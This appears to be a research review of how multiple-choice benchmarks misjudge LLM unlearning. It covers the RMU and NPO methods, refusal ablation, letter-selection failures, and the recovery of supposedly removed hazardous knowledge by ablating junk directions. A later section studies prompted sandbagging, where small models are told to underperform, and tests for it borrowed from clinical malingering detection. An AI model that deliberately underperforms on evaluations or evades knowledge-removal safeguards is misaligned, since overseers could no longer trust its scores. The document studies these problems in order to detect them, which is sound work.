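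In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) removed directions linked to hints about a user's race, gender or age, rather than to refusal, and found that general benchmark performance largely survived. This result also does not rule out a change in how the models guess.

Checking for such a change after refusal ablation would take little extra work, because the MMLU run already records a letter for every question. The check would compare how often each letter is chosen by the original model, the refusal-ablated model and the models with a random direction removed. If only the refusal-ablated model shifts, the refusal direction probably also affects the choice of letter. If removing random directions causes similar shifts, the letter preference is sensitive to small changes in the weights.

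## Evidence from models trained to forget

Unlike compression or steering, unlearning is meant to lower test scores on one subject, and researchers usually consider it successful when scores fall to chance. A model that kept its knowledge but could no longer choose the right letter would also score at chance.

### The WMDP test

The standard test is WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), together with the unlearning method RMU. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, which stand in for knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or attack computers. After unlearning, accuracy on WMDP should fall towards 25% while accuracy on MMLU holds steady. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still use this pair of tests.

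*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) argues that a model that has unlearned a subject should guess at random, so accuracy close to 25% indicates success. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) treats lower accuracy as stronger unlearning, without setting a lower limit.

But any model whose choice ignores the content of the options also averages 25% on a balanced test, because, as *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* points out, its accuracies for the four key letters add up to 100%. Three hypothetical models illustrate this:

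| Model | Keyed A | Keyed B | Keyed C | Keyed D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant, guesses evenly | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Always answers "A" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Writes gibberish, letter scores lean to A | 55% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 25% |

The model that writes gibberish still gets a score because the letter readout always returns a letter.

*ICCU* (2026) puts refusal rules into the prompt and offers a fifth option, E, for questions that match a rule. When the model chooses E, the scoring sets its expected accuracy on that question to 25%. The score looks like ignorance, although the prompt removes nothing from the weights.

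A stable MMLU score shows that the model can still match options to letters on ordinary questions. But an edit triggered by hazardous text could disrupt that matching on WMDP and leave it intact on MMLU.

There is also reason to expect a model that knows no hazardous biology to score above 25%. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions, close to the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues reported. Options such as "All of the above" are also usually correct, and the small model Gemma-2b-it tended to choose them regardless of their position. It answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 orders of the options, and for 39 of these it did so even without the question.

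Even O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored about 40% on the full biology test. An unlearned model that scores 27% has apparently also stopped using the clues, which losing facts about pathogens would not explain. WMDP-Bio Robust reduces this problem, but most unlearning papers report the full test.

### How RMU could disturb the choice of letter

RMU stands for representation misdirection for unlearning. It trains the model on hazardous text x_f and ordinary text x_r to minimise

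‖M(x_f) − c·u‖² + λ‖M(x_r) − M₀(x_r)‖²

Here M is the hidden state at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and M₀ is the hidden state at the same layer of the original model. The vector u has a random direction that is fixed throughout training, and c sets the target vector's length. The first term pushes the hidden states on all hazardous text towards the same meaningless vector. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the hidden states on ordinary text close to their original values.

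Transformers rescale the hidden state before each component uses it, so adding a long vector shrinks everything else in it. If a hidden state of length 10 gains a perpendicular vector of length 100, rescaling shrinks its original content to about a tenth of its former size. The attention heads that link an option to its letter would then receive a much weaker signal. Because the added vector is nearly the same on every hazardous question, it could also favour the same letter each time. If this conjecture is right, the model would repeatedly choose one letter on WMDP but not on MMLU.

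*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, tested how much of the lower score depends on the added vector. It compared the chat model Zephyr-7B-beta with an RMU version that the method's developers had released. On hazardous prompts, the RMU model wrote gibberish. From layer 8 onwards, its hidden states diverged sharply from those of the original model and became much larger in norm.

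The researchers averaged the difference between the two models' hidden states over a set of hazardous prompts, which gave them one "junk" direction for biology and one for cybersecurity. They removed both directions from the RMU model's hidden states, the same operation as refusal ablation. The model wrote coherent text again and regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on the biology questions and 45% of what it had lost on cybersecurity.

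Removing two directions cannot teach a model hundreds of answers, so most of the recovered accuracy must come from information that RMU had left in place. Clues in the answer options, such as their length, are unlikely to explain all of the recovery. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) measured an accuracy of 66.5% on WMDP-Bio for the original Zephyr and about 30% for an RMU version. If the same figures apply here, regaining 71% of the gap would bring the score to about 56%, well above the 42% to 46% that a model would get by always choosing the longest option.

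This does not show that RMU mainly disrupts the choice of letter. The junk enters at layer 8, early enough that it could also block recall, and the note reports accuracy but not how often the model chose each letter.

The remaining gap may be real damage. After the repair, the model answered one virology question fluently but contradicted the original model. The researchers suspect that RMU repurposes neurons that used to contribute to correct answers, so that they now write junk. If so, blocking the junk would not restore the neurons' old contribution. The researchers' preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

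### Forgetting what the training text never taught

Another way to judge a lower WMDP score is to check whether the unlearning text contains the answers. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) searched this text for longer words from the correct options. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

Many of the matches were coincidental. For example, one question is about where to place a protective value near a function's return address, and the matching document mentions the address of a network card. Of five matches that Hu and colleagues examined, only one involved related knowledge. They estimate that the text contains the knowledge tested by roughly 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions. With only five matches examined, the true share could plausibly be as high as a third.

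Hu and colleagues' own method, which lowers the probability of the most informative words in the unlearning text, reduced cybersecurity accuracy by only about 3 to 5 points, while RMU reduced it much more. They conclude that an apparently deeper loss can come from removed knowledge or from broader disruption of the model's abilities. Some questions require working through a short program, which is a skill rather than a fact that a document could supply.

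The argument is weaker for biology, where most answers share a word with the text. It also does not show which step was disrupted. A model could lose the ability to reason about code, compare the options or find the right letter.

### How NPO flattens the letter scores

NPO, negative preference optimisation, acts on the model's output instead of its hidden states. Let π be the probability that the model in training gives to a piece of text it should forget, and π₀ the probability that the original gives it. NPO minimises

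(2/β) · log( 1 + (π/π₀)^β )

The NPO loss and its gradient both shrink as the text becomes less probable, and β controls how soon the gradient falls. The gradient with respect to the log-probability is 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is π/π₀, so it starts at 1. When the text has become a thousand times less probable, the gradient is still 0.67 if β is 0.1 and 0.97 if β is 0.01. NPO can therefore keep lowering probabilities long after the model has stopped producing the text. Researchers often add a second term to protect ordinary text, but the damage may still spread to any prompt that resembles the hazardous material, including the model's choice of letter after "Answer:".

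Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, applied both methods to Llama-3 8B Instruct and looked at the logits of the four letters, the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities:

| | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio accuracy | 28% | 27% |
| MMLU accuracy | 46% | 60% |
| Logits of A to D | Near zero and almost equal | In the original range, but reordered |
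| Most probable tokens | Meaningless, with very high logits | Lower logits than under NPO |

The two models' scores on WMDP-Bio are one point apart, but they reached them differently. Under NPO, the letters have become unlikely next tokens, and the readout chooses from four nearly equal scores. A tiny constant advantage for one letter would decide every question. Exact ties would also favour "A" in common numerical software, which returns the first of several equal maxima. Under RMU, the letters still have distinct scores, but their order has changed. Lost knowledge or a damaged link between options and letters could cause this.

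On one question about viruses, both unlearned models chose D where the original had correctly chosen B. When they had to write an answer, NPO repeated the same string and RMU produced a sentence unrelated to the question. These written answers show that neither model was answering the question in any normal sense, but one shared D is not evidence of a letter preference.

Fan and colleagues also trained the unlearned models briefly on unrelated tasks: solving school mathematics problems, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. This raised the models' WMDP accuracy, more so for the NPO model than for the RMU model. None of these tasks teaches biology, so part of NPO's low score probably came from a general fault in answering, as in the unlearned Llama model that recovered after training on mathematics.

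A model with a low letter score may also retain knowledge that a further edit brings back. In a model trained with NPO to forget text from the Harry Potter books, quantising the weights to 4 bits raised a score for remembered content from 2.1 to 30.3. On WMDP, the NPO model's score stayed at 28% regardless of precision. Fan and colleagues infer that removing knowledge of a subject withstands quantisation better than removing particular texts. But the book test scores written answers, and WMDP scores letters. If NPO had disabled the model's ability to choose a letter, the WMDP score might not reflect any recovered knowledge.

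### Adding "I don't know" to the options

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, gave Zephyr and its unlearned versions a fifth option on WMDP-Bio: "Sorry, I don't know the answer". They published how often each model chose each option:

| Option chosen | Original | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23.2% | 1.3% | 9.6% |
| B | 19.6% | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| C | 23.3% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| D | 21.5% | 2.4% | 9.3% |
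| E (don't know) | 12.4% | 94.2% | 62.5% |

The researchers compared the probabilities of the option texts, not the letters, so a preference for the letter E cannot explain the shift, which is towards the option's meaning. If the prompt listed the options, a preference for the last position could have added to the shift.

The NPO model may choose "I don't know" simply because of how it was trained, rather than because it recognises its own ignorance. NPO trains the model to give hazardous biology a low probability. Four of the options contain biology, while "I don't know" is an everyday sentence, so it may win because it is the only option that the training did not push down. A useful control would be an equally ordinary but irrelevant option, such as "Sorry, the shop is closed today". If the NPO model chose that almost as often, its choice of "I don't know" would be weak evidence about what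 it knows.

The table also shows how much the 25% score depends on forcing a choice. With five options, the NPO model can be right on at most 5.9% of the questions, because it chooses E on the rest. With four letters, the same method scores 26%. The model's ranking of the four biology options on the questions where it chose E would be more informative. If the correct option usually ranked second, after E, the information would have survived.

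When the RMU model still chose one of A to D, it chose each between 23% and 27% of the time, almost exactly as the original model did. So text scoring gives no sign that RMU favours one position in the list. The NPO model chose D for 41% of its remaining answers, but that is only about 30 out of 75.

Another result in the same paper does point to a problem with letters. Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 200 answers per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k answers would be right. If a model guessed at random each time, this chance would be 1 − 0.75^k, or 44% for two answers and 90% for eight. For the NPO model it stayed at 26% up to k = 128, even with highly random sampling, so the model's answers to each question must have been nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

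A strong preference for one letter would have this effect, as would a scoring rule that assigns a default when a sample contains no readable letter. The researchers attribute the flat curve to forgetting so aggressive that it disrupted answer selection. The result is hard to reconcile with the nearly equal letter scores that Fan and colleagues found, since sampling from those scores should give varied letters. The two groups used different base models, so NPO may disrupt the choice of letter in more than one way.

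For RMU, the chance of a right answer rose with k. This alone is weak evidence of surviving knowledge, because repeated guessing also eventually produces a right answer. On a test about invented authors, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that the rate rose from 17% to 62% over 128 samples even for a model never trained on the facts. RMU models' written answers are sometimes more informative. In one published example, the model chose a wrong option, but its written answer included part of the correct one.

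### Answers that are not letters

A researcher can also let the model write its next token and check whether it is a letter at all. Jang and colleagues accepted an answer only if that token was exactly A, B, C or D. Anything else, such as a refusal, an explanation or gibberish, counted as unreadable and received a score of 25%, the expected result of a guess. They compared RMU with ELM, a method that trains a model to respond like a novice in the subject:

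| Method | Readable answers | Accuracy on readable answers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 40% | about 40% | about 30% |
| ELM | 90% | about 30% | about 30% |

For RMU, the overall score is 0.40 × 40% plus 0.60 × 25%, or 31%. Nearly half of that comes from the 25% that the researchers assigned to unreadable answers. ELM gets almost the same score from answers that the model did give. The totals alone don't show that the RMU model mostly fails to answer, while the ELM model mostly answers wrongly.

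The 40% accuracy on RMU's readable answers does not show hidden knowledge of biology, because always choosing the longest option does slightly better on the full test. The readable answers may also come from an unusual set of questions, since RMU is triggered by hazardous text and might interfere least where a question looks harmless. The original model's accuracy on those same questions would be the right comparison.

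Jang and colleagues found that accuracy based on the letter readout closely tracked accuracy based on the written token. They take this as evidence that a bad output format is not masking the models' knowledge. The result does make it unlikely that the models usually ranked the right letter just below an unreadable token. However, the models could still be failing to link options to letters, which would lower both measures together.

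### Ten scientific claims in all 24 orders

In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tried to make models forget findings from particular papers, some of them since retracted. Before and after unlearning, they asked a model ten four-option questions with the options in all 24 possible orders, for a total of 240 prompts. The model answered 227 correctly (94.6%) before unlearning and 114 (47.5%) afterwards.

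They report that the drop persisted at every answer position and conclude that a change in positional preference is unlikely to fully explain it. They do not publish the figures for each position or name the unlearning method used in this test.

The total on its own fits several explanations. Each option stands at A in 6 of the 24 orders, so a model that always answers "A" gets 6 right per question. Suppose that it answers three questions correctly in every order and gives "A" to the other seven:

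3 × 24 + 7 × 6 = 114

This is exactly the observed number. But such a model would be right on all 60 prompts where the correct answer is A, and accuracy fell at every position, so the model did not have a single favourite letter for all the questions. If each of the seven questions had its own favourite letter, the total would again be 114, and accuracy could fall at every position. Random guessing on those seven questions would also give 114 on average. Counting how often the model chose each letter on each question would distinguish these cases.

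Ten questions are enough to conclude that accuracy fell, but too few to estimate how much the model forgot or to compare unlearning methods. The 240 answers are not independent, because a model that has lost a claim will tend to get that question wrong in most of the 24 answer orders. The standard error of the score after unlearning is 3 points if the answers are treated as independent, and about 16 if each question counts as one observation. The 47-point drop is about three times the larger figure.

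The main experiment gives better evidence about the knowledge itself. Paul and colleagues wrote two sets of differently worded questions about the same claims, trained the model to forget one set, and tested it on both. One method raises the model's error on the answers it should forget while training it on others it should keep. With this method, OLMo's accuracy on the unlearned computer science questions fell from 94.2% to 58.2%, but its accuracy on the other set fell only from 89.2% to 88.2%. The model had evidently kept most of the claims and stopped giving the answers to particular questions.

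In some other runs, accuracy fell on both sets of questions. When Llama-3 8B unlearned medical claims with a version of NPO, its accuracy fell from 71.9% to 26.7% on the unlearned questions and from 56.5% to 15.4% on the others. Its MMLU accuracy also fell, from 64.8% to 47.3%, so general damage may explain much of the apparent forgetting.

This kind of training could directly affect which letter the model chooses, because the unlearning set includes multiple-choice questions whose stored answer is just a letter. Making the model less likely to give that answer can mean lowering the probability of "C" after one particular question, without changing what the model knows about the claim. True-or-false questions raise the same concern. In two published examples where the right answer was "True", all five unlearning methods changed the answer to "False". Lowering the probability of "True" is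 enough to produce this change when the model has only two words to choose from.

A small test without answer options avoids this problem. On 50 open questions, unlearning raised the average negative log-likelihood of the correct answers from 1.39 to 2.59. If these are averages per token, the typical probability of a token in a correct answer fell from about 25% to 7.5%. Unlearning therefore made the text of the correct answers less probable, not just their letters, but the test had no control questions to show whether other answers also became less probable.

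### The missing letter counts

Few papers report how often a model chose each answer letter before and after unlearning, and most give only accuracy. The table from Reisizadeh and colleagues comes closest, but it uses five options and scores the option texts rather than the letters. Fan and colleagues show the letters' logits but don't count how often the model chose each letter.

As with refusal ablation, counting the answer letters would take little extra work. RMU's developers have released their models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the comparison. With 1,273 biology questions, a letter's share has a standard error of about 1.2 points, small enough to detect a moderate shift. Counting the letters on MMLU as well would help explain any shift. If the letter shares shifted on WMDP-Bio but not on MMLU, hazardous text would probably be the trigger. A similar shift on both would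 suggest that unlearning had changed how the model answers multiple-choice questions in general.

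## Scores below chance and deliberate wrong answers

On a balanced four-option test, blind guessing and always choosing the same letter both give an expected score of 25%. A model can score lower by avoiding the correct option, but to do so reliably it needs some information about which option is correct. Clinical psychologists use the same reasoning to catch people who pretend to have lost an ability.

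### Testing people who feign a deficit

Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes a theft suspect in Japan who answered "I do not know" to almost everything, including single-digit sums. Tsuji laid out two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. In more than ten trials, the man chose the less valuable set every time. That set was sometimes on the left and sometimes had more coins, so no simple habit explains his errors. Someone who could not tell which set was worth more would have a (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, chance of being wrong ten times in a row, so the man could evidently add up the coins.

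Psychologists long called this symptom validity testing. They now usually speak of performance validity tests, according to *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment* (Sweet, Heilbronner and colleagues, 2021). Malingering is feigning for an external reward, and *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) describes scores below chance as its best indicator. But Sweet and colleagues warn against equating an invalid test result with malingering, which also requires intent and a motive.

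### The binomial test

If a test-taker gets each of n answers right independently with probability p, the chance of x or fewer right answers is

P(X ≤ x) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to x

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. For blind guessing among four options, p is 0.25. A model that gets 15 out of 100 questions right is 10 below the expected 25, and the formula gives a probability of 1.1% for a score this low or lower. With 17 right the probability is 3.8%, and with 18 it is 6.3%.

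The test is weaker with more answer options, because guessing produces wrong answers more often. The probability of guessing wrong ten times in a row is 5.6% with four options, compared with 0.1% in the coin test.

The score also shows how much avoidance there must have been. Suppose that a test-taker gives the right answer on a share w of the questions, avoids it on a share v, and guesses on the rest. With K options and an expected accuracy of a,

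v = 1 − K·a + (K − 1)·w

Since w cannot be negative, v is at least 1 − K·a. A test-taker with an expected accuracy of 15% on four-option questions therefore avoided the right answer on at least 40% of them.

### Why a score at chance proves nothing

By the same formula, avoidance produces an expected score of exactly 25% whenever the test-taker avoids three known answers for each one given. For example, a model that knows 40% of the answers could give the right one on 10% of the questions, avoid it on 30% and guess on the other 60%. Its expected accuracy would be 10% + 15% = 25%, the same as for a model that knows nothing.

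Many people who feign a deficit do something similar. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) report in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that scores below chance identified only 40% to 60% of feigners in earlier laboratory studies. About 45% to 50% of participants deliberately mixed right and wrong answers to stay near chance.

In a study by Orthey and colleagues, 73 people used this strategy when asked to pretend to be red-green colour-blind. The standard version of the test had 100 choices between a red and a green square. The number of right answers did not distinguish these people from simulated guessers, but the order of their right and wrong answers did so moderately well, because people trying to look random switch between the two too often.

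The person-fit statistic that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used might not detect a language model that did the same, because it largely missed models told to change their behaviour on every question.

*Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury* treats even a score at or near chance as a sign of an invalid clinical test, because most people with a history of brain injury score well above chance. Unlearning researchers, in contrast, often aim for a chance score.

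### Low scores without deliberate avoidance

A model can score reliably below chance without knowing the subject. In WMDP-Bio, the longest option is correct in 46% of questions. A model that never chose the longest option and guessed among the other three would be right on 54%/3, or 18%. On 1,273 questions, this is almost six standard errors below 25%. The binomial test would correctly detect that the model's choices are related to the right answers, but the relation would come from option length rather than knowledge of biology. Repeating the test with the question text hidden would reveal this, because the score would stay near 18%.

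False beliefs can have the same effect if they lead the model to the same tempting distractors. An uneven answer key can too, as it did for the ternary model that answered "A". Cyclic reordering balances the key, but it does not remove the effect of false beliefs, because the model can choose a tempting distractor in every ordering. The binomial test should count each question once, not once per ordering.

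A score below chance can also come from a plain mistake. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, which applies the binomial test to hearing tests, lists technical and procedural errors alongside malingering as reasons for such a score. In a test of a language model, a script might rotate the options without updating the answer key. A model that knew every answer would then score 0%. Running the unedited model through the same script would expose the error.

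### Small models told to underperform

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether the clinical method can detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Cacioli told Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini to underperform and to answer like a much weaker model. Each model received 500 MMLU-Pro questions in each of four subjects, with ten options per question, so chance was 10%.

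Before running the experiment, Cacioli registered the prediction that at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject would score significantly below chance, but none did. The lowest score was 15.6%, by Llama on law. The instruction had little effect on Qwen and Phi, which gave the same answer as before to most questions.

When instructed to underperform, Llama mainly shifted its answers towards the middle letters, choosing E on 31.8% of the questions and F on 26.1%. Its accuracy rose by 32.7 points on physics questions whose correct answer was E and fell by 22.7 points on those whose correct answer was A.

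Qwen and Phi were able to avoid right answers when instructed to, so inability does not explain their lack of below-chance scores without that instruction. When told to choose the option least likely to be correct, Qwen scored 2.4% on economics and Phi 3.0%. Over the four subjects, Qwen averaged 5.7% and Phi 5.0%, which is roughly four standard errors below 10%, given about 670 questions per model. Llama stayed above chance even with this instruction and scored 34.3% on psychology.

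### What happened when the options moved

Llama might have favoured the middle letters because the most tempting wrong options happened to be there. To check this, the follow-up study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, repeated the test with the options in their original order and rotated by one to nine places. It used the same three models and 2,000 questions. Qwen and Phi again changed little. For Llama, the instruction to underperform lowered normalised entropy from 0.972 to 0.681 and accuracy from 38.0% to 21.7%.

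The letter shares hardly changed when the options were rotated. Llama chose E, F and G on 51.2%, 17.2% and 12.1% of the questions in the original order, and on 49.9%, 17.5% and 12.8% after rotation. Llama therefore favours these letters or their positions, but the rotation cannot separate the two. The size of the preference is less certain, because E's share was 20 percentage points lower in the first study, which used the same model and questions, for unclear reasons.

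If Llama chose purely by letter, it should give the same letter to a question before and after rotation. Cacioli had set a threshold of 50% for this, but Llama kept its letter on only 37.3% of the questions, contrary to the prediction. On another 19.7%, it chose the same option under its new letter, and on the remaining 43.0% it changed both letter and option.

If the model drew a letter independently each time, with the shares above, about 31% of the questions would keep their letter by chance and about 8% would keep their option. In fact, 37.3% kept their letter, which is only slightly higher, but 19.7% kept their option, which is more than twice the chance rate. So the content of the options influenced which questions received which letter, even though the overall letter shares were stable.

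Accuracy by key letter supports this. After rotation, Llama chose E on 72.1% of the questions where E was correct. If a tenth of the questions were keyed E, its overall share of 49.9% implies that it chose E on (49.9% − 0.1 × 72.1%)/0.9, or about 47%, of the others. The same calculation works for F and G:

| Letter | Chosen when correct | Chosen when another letter is correct |
|---|---|---|
| E | 72.1% | 47.4% |
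| F | 33.3% | 15.7% |
| G | 34.0% | 10.4% |

A model that ignored content would have equal figures within each row, and one that avoided right answers would have lower figures in the first column. Llama was more likely to choose each letter when that letter was correct. Its answer selection failed, but its choices still reflected some of its knowledge.

Corrected for guessing with the know-or-guess formula, accuracy fell from 31% to 13%. The instruction did not change the weights, so if the knowledge was intact, the preference overrode roughly 58% of the answers Llama could otherwise have given without guessing.

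### An instruction to avoid the right answer

Comparing scores on easy and hard questions is another way to look for avoidance. Orthey and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people feigning a deficit scored below chance on easy items and closer to chance on hard ones. A model that avoids right answers should show the same pattern, since it can only avoid right answers it can identify.

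In a third study, Cacioli correlated the difficulty of each question with whether the model got it right under various instructions. Avoidance should produce a positive correlation, because the model would be right more often on hard questions. When Llama-3-8B was told to underperform, the correlation was −0.371. It was still more likely to be right on easy questions, even though it answered E half the time.

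Cacioli also explicitly told the model to identify the most likely answer and then choose a different one. Llama-3-8B answered "I" on 99.9% of the questions and scored 9.9%, which is chance. It also answered "I" when the prompt contained the answer format but no question, so it had apparently fallen back on a default letter. The correlation with difficulty was now +0.069, which could come from the default letter alone rather than from slight avoidance. A model that always answers "I" is right only on questions where I is the correct answer, and with honest instructions Llama did worse on questions whose correct answer was towards the end of the list.

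These experiments used explicit instructions and models with at most 8 billion parameters, all released in 2024. Larger models may be able to follow the two-step instruction. If they did, their scores could fall below chance without any shift towards one letter, so letter counts would not reveal that they were avoiding correct answers.

### Knowledge stored in reverse

Unlearning could make a model avoid correct answers without any instruction to do so. Gradient ascent, one of the simplest methods, trains a model to make the correct answer less probable. *Unlearners Can Lie* points out that the objective of gradient ascent has no limit, because −log p keeps growing as the probability p approaches zero. On a multiple-choice test, the correct option could then become the least probable one.

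If the model gave the correct option the lowest probability on every question, it would score 0%, but anyone who chose its least probable option would score 100%. Someone who knew only that the model's first choice was wrong would have to guess among the other three options and would score 33% on average.

A test for successful unlearning can easily miss scores below chance. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) counts a subject as forgotten if accuracy is at most 35%, which is three standard errors above chance for its smallest group of about 184 questions. It sets no lower limit, so a model that scored 5% would pass. A limit three standard errors below chance would be about 15%.

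In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) train multimodal models, which process images as well as text, to forget facts about invented people. They argue that the correct answer should rank neither first nor last, because ranking it last would store recoverable "anti-knowledge". Their method lowers the probability of the words that contain the answer and separately trains the model to say that it doesn't know.

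Yet their method scored only 1.67% on forgotten questions with Qwen3-VL-4B, or 2 right out of 120, when guessing would give about 30. The standard test lets the model refuse and counts a refusal as wrong, so the low score may reflect refusals rather than the problem they warn about. In a control experiment on the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, the original model scored 0% when a prompt told it to reply "I don't know" and 43.3% when it had to give a letter.

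For the 8-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues also tested their own method with a letter required:

| | Original | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, refusal allowed | 61.7% | 5.0% |
| Accuracy, letter required, fixed order | 64.2% | 15.8% |
| Accuracy, letter required, four cyclic orderings | 56.0% | 27.7% |
| Correct option ranked last, fixed order | 0.8% | 24.2% |

Requiring a letter raises the unlearned model's score from 5.0% to 15.8%, or 19 out of 120. That is still low, and the binomial test gives a 1.1% probability of scoring this low or lower by guessing. But the model ranked the correct option first on 19 questions, second on 36, third on 36 and last on 29. Choosing its least probable option would therefore be right on 24.2% of questions, no better than guessing. Ruling out its first choice and guessing among the rest would give 28%.

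The low score also disappears when the options rotate, which suggests that much of it came from the positions of the correct options. The published results therefore give no sign that this model generally stores its knowledge in reverse, though they cannot rule this out for a small share of the questions. With only 120 questions, the true rate at which the correct option ranks last could be as high as 32%, which would be consistent with about 9% of the answers being stored in reverse and the rest being ranked at random.

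A variant of the method in the same paper looks more suspicious. Chen and colleagues left out the training that preserves other knowledge, and the model then refused every question about the people it was supposed to remember. When it had to give a letter on the forgotten questions, it got 10 of 120 right (8.3%). Guessing would produce a score this low about 3 times in a million. The paper does not give the ranks or a rotated score for this variant, so the cause could be reversed knowledge or a strong preference for a letter that was rarely correct.

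Chen and colleagues report no letter-required test for the 4-billion-parameter model that scored 1.67%. The score shows that the model stopped giving the right answers, but not how the model now ranks them.

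## Judging a safety edit from these measurements

Unlearning should remove hazardous knowledge, while other safety edits, such as training a model to flatter its users less, should change behaviour but not knowledge. A drop in a letter score can mislead in both cases. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025), a survey, warns that a measure poorly matched to its target produces "false suppression or false damage estimates".

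| Aim of the edit | Selection failure mistaken for knowledge loss | Knowledge loss mistaken for selection failure |
|---|---|---|
| Remove knowledge | False assurance: a model that still holds the hazardous material passes as safe | The developer rejects an edit that worked |
| Change only behaviour | An invented capability cost: the developer drops a useful safety measure | The developer releases a damaged model |

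The two aims also reverse the burden of proof. A developer who says that unlearning worked is claiming that the knowledge is gone. One sound test that finds it refutes the claim, but a failed search does not rule out routes that nobody tried. Xu and colleagues therefore limit a claim of removal to the routes, conditions and times that researchers tested, and they do not count an untested component as a pass. A developer who says that a behavioural edit did no harm is claiming that the knowledge is still there, so one sound test that finds it at its old level supports the claim, even if the model chooses answer letters badly.

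A low score that could reflect either lost knowledge or disrupted answer selection should therefore not be taken to show that unlearning removed the knowledge or that a behavioural edit damaged it. Broken letter selection is still a fault if people use the model to pick from lists.

Even a perfect match in outputs does not prove that knowledge has been removed. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean, then trained it to copy the output probabilities of a model that had seen only English. The two models' outputs became almost indistinguishable, but when both models received further training on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A new model that started with random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the bilingual model's advantage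 must have come from something left in its weights.

### What score to expect without the knowledge

Many unlearning studies aim for 25% on a four-option test. A better target is the score of a reference model, which had the same training except for the material to be forgotten. For example, the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues scored about 35% on the robust biology questions. If no reference model exists, one can estimate its score. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that 20 of 128 sampled WMDP cybersecurity questions tested harmless knowledge. A model that guessed on the other 108 and kept its original accuracy of 58% on those 20 would score about 30%.

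A score below the reference model's is a warning sign that the edit may have disrupted answer selection. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which trains a model so that hazardous text no longer produces its usual internal activations. On the lettered biology questions, circuit-broken models scored slightly lower than the filtered models, which had hardly seen the material, but they scored slightly higher on the fill-in questions.

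Another of their tests suggests why. When the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well, but adding circuit breaking made them worse at this task. Circuit breaking therefore interferes with using information, even when it is in the prompt. That can be a useful safeguard, but it is different from the model lacking the knowledge.

### An audit of 234 unlearned models

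In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) compared 234 unlearned models with reference models. They took three models that answer questions about images and fine-tuned them on sets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They then applied six unlearning methods, each at three strengths, to make the models forget 100 of the questions. Each reference model was trained only on the other 900.

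The reference models still answered 77% to 85% of the 100 questions correctly, because other knowledge was often enough to work out the answer. Pushing an unlearned model down to 25% would have overshot that target by more than 50 points.

Khan and colleagues called a model healthy if its accuracy on the retained questions was at least 0.70, and collapsed otherwise. The 64 collapsed models had an average accuracy of 30% to 42% on the forgotten questions, so a ranking that rewards low scores would favour them. Among these models, those with lower accuracy on the forgotten questions were almost always further from the reference model's scores on forgotten and retained questions. Among the 170 healthy models, those with lower accuracy on the forgotten questions tended to be closer to the reference scores, and this held for thresholds from 0.60 to 0.80. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*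 (2026) also sets collapsed models aside before comparing unlearning methods.

The 0.70 gate would exclude a model that answers "A" to every four-option question, since it would get only about a quarter of the retained questions right, but not a model that answers "A" only on the forgotten subject. Passing the gate also does not make a model equivalent to the reference. Compared with the original model, 132 of the healthy models had scores closer to the reference model's, but 159 had internal activations further from the reference model's.

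Reordering the options showed that two of the three starting models had mostly memorised the questions in one particular order. Khan and colleagues therefore retrained one of them on four orders of every question, kept the reversed order for testing, and produced 36 more unlearned models. When these models answered a forgotten ScienceQA question wrongly in the original order, which was the one used for unlearning, they answered it correctly in every other order tested 25% of the time, compared with 6% for the reference model. We would expect this pattern if the unlearning suppressed a particular letter and left the knowledge in place.

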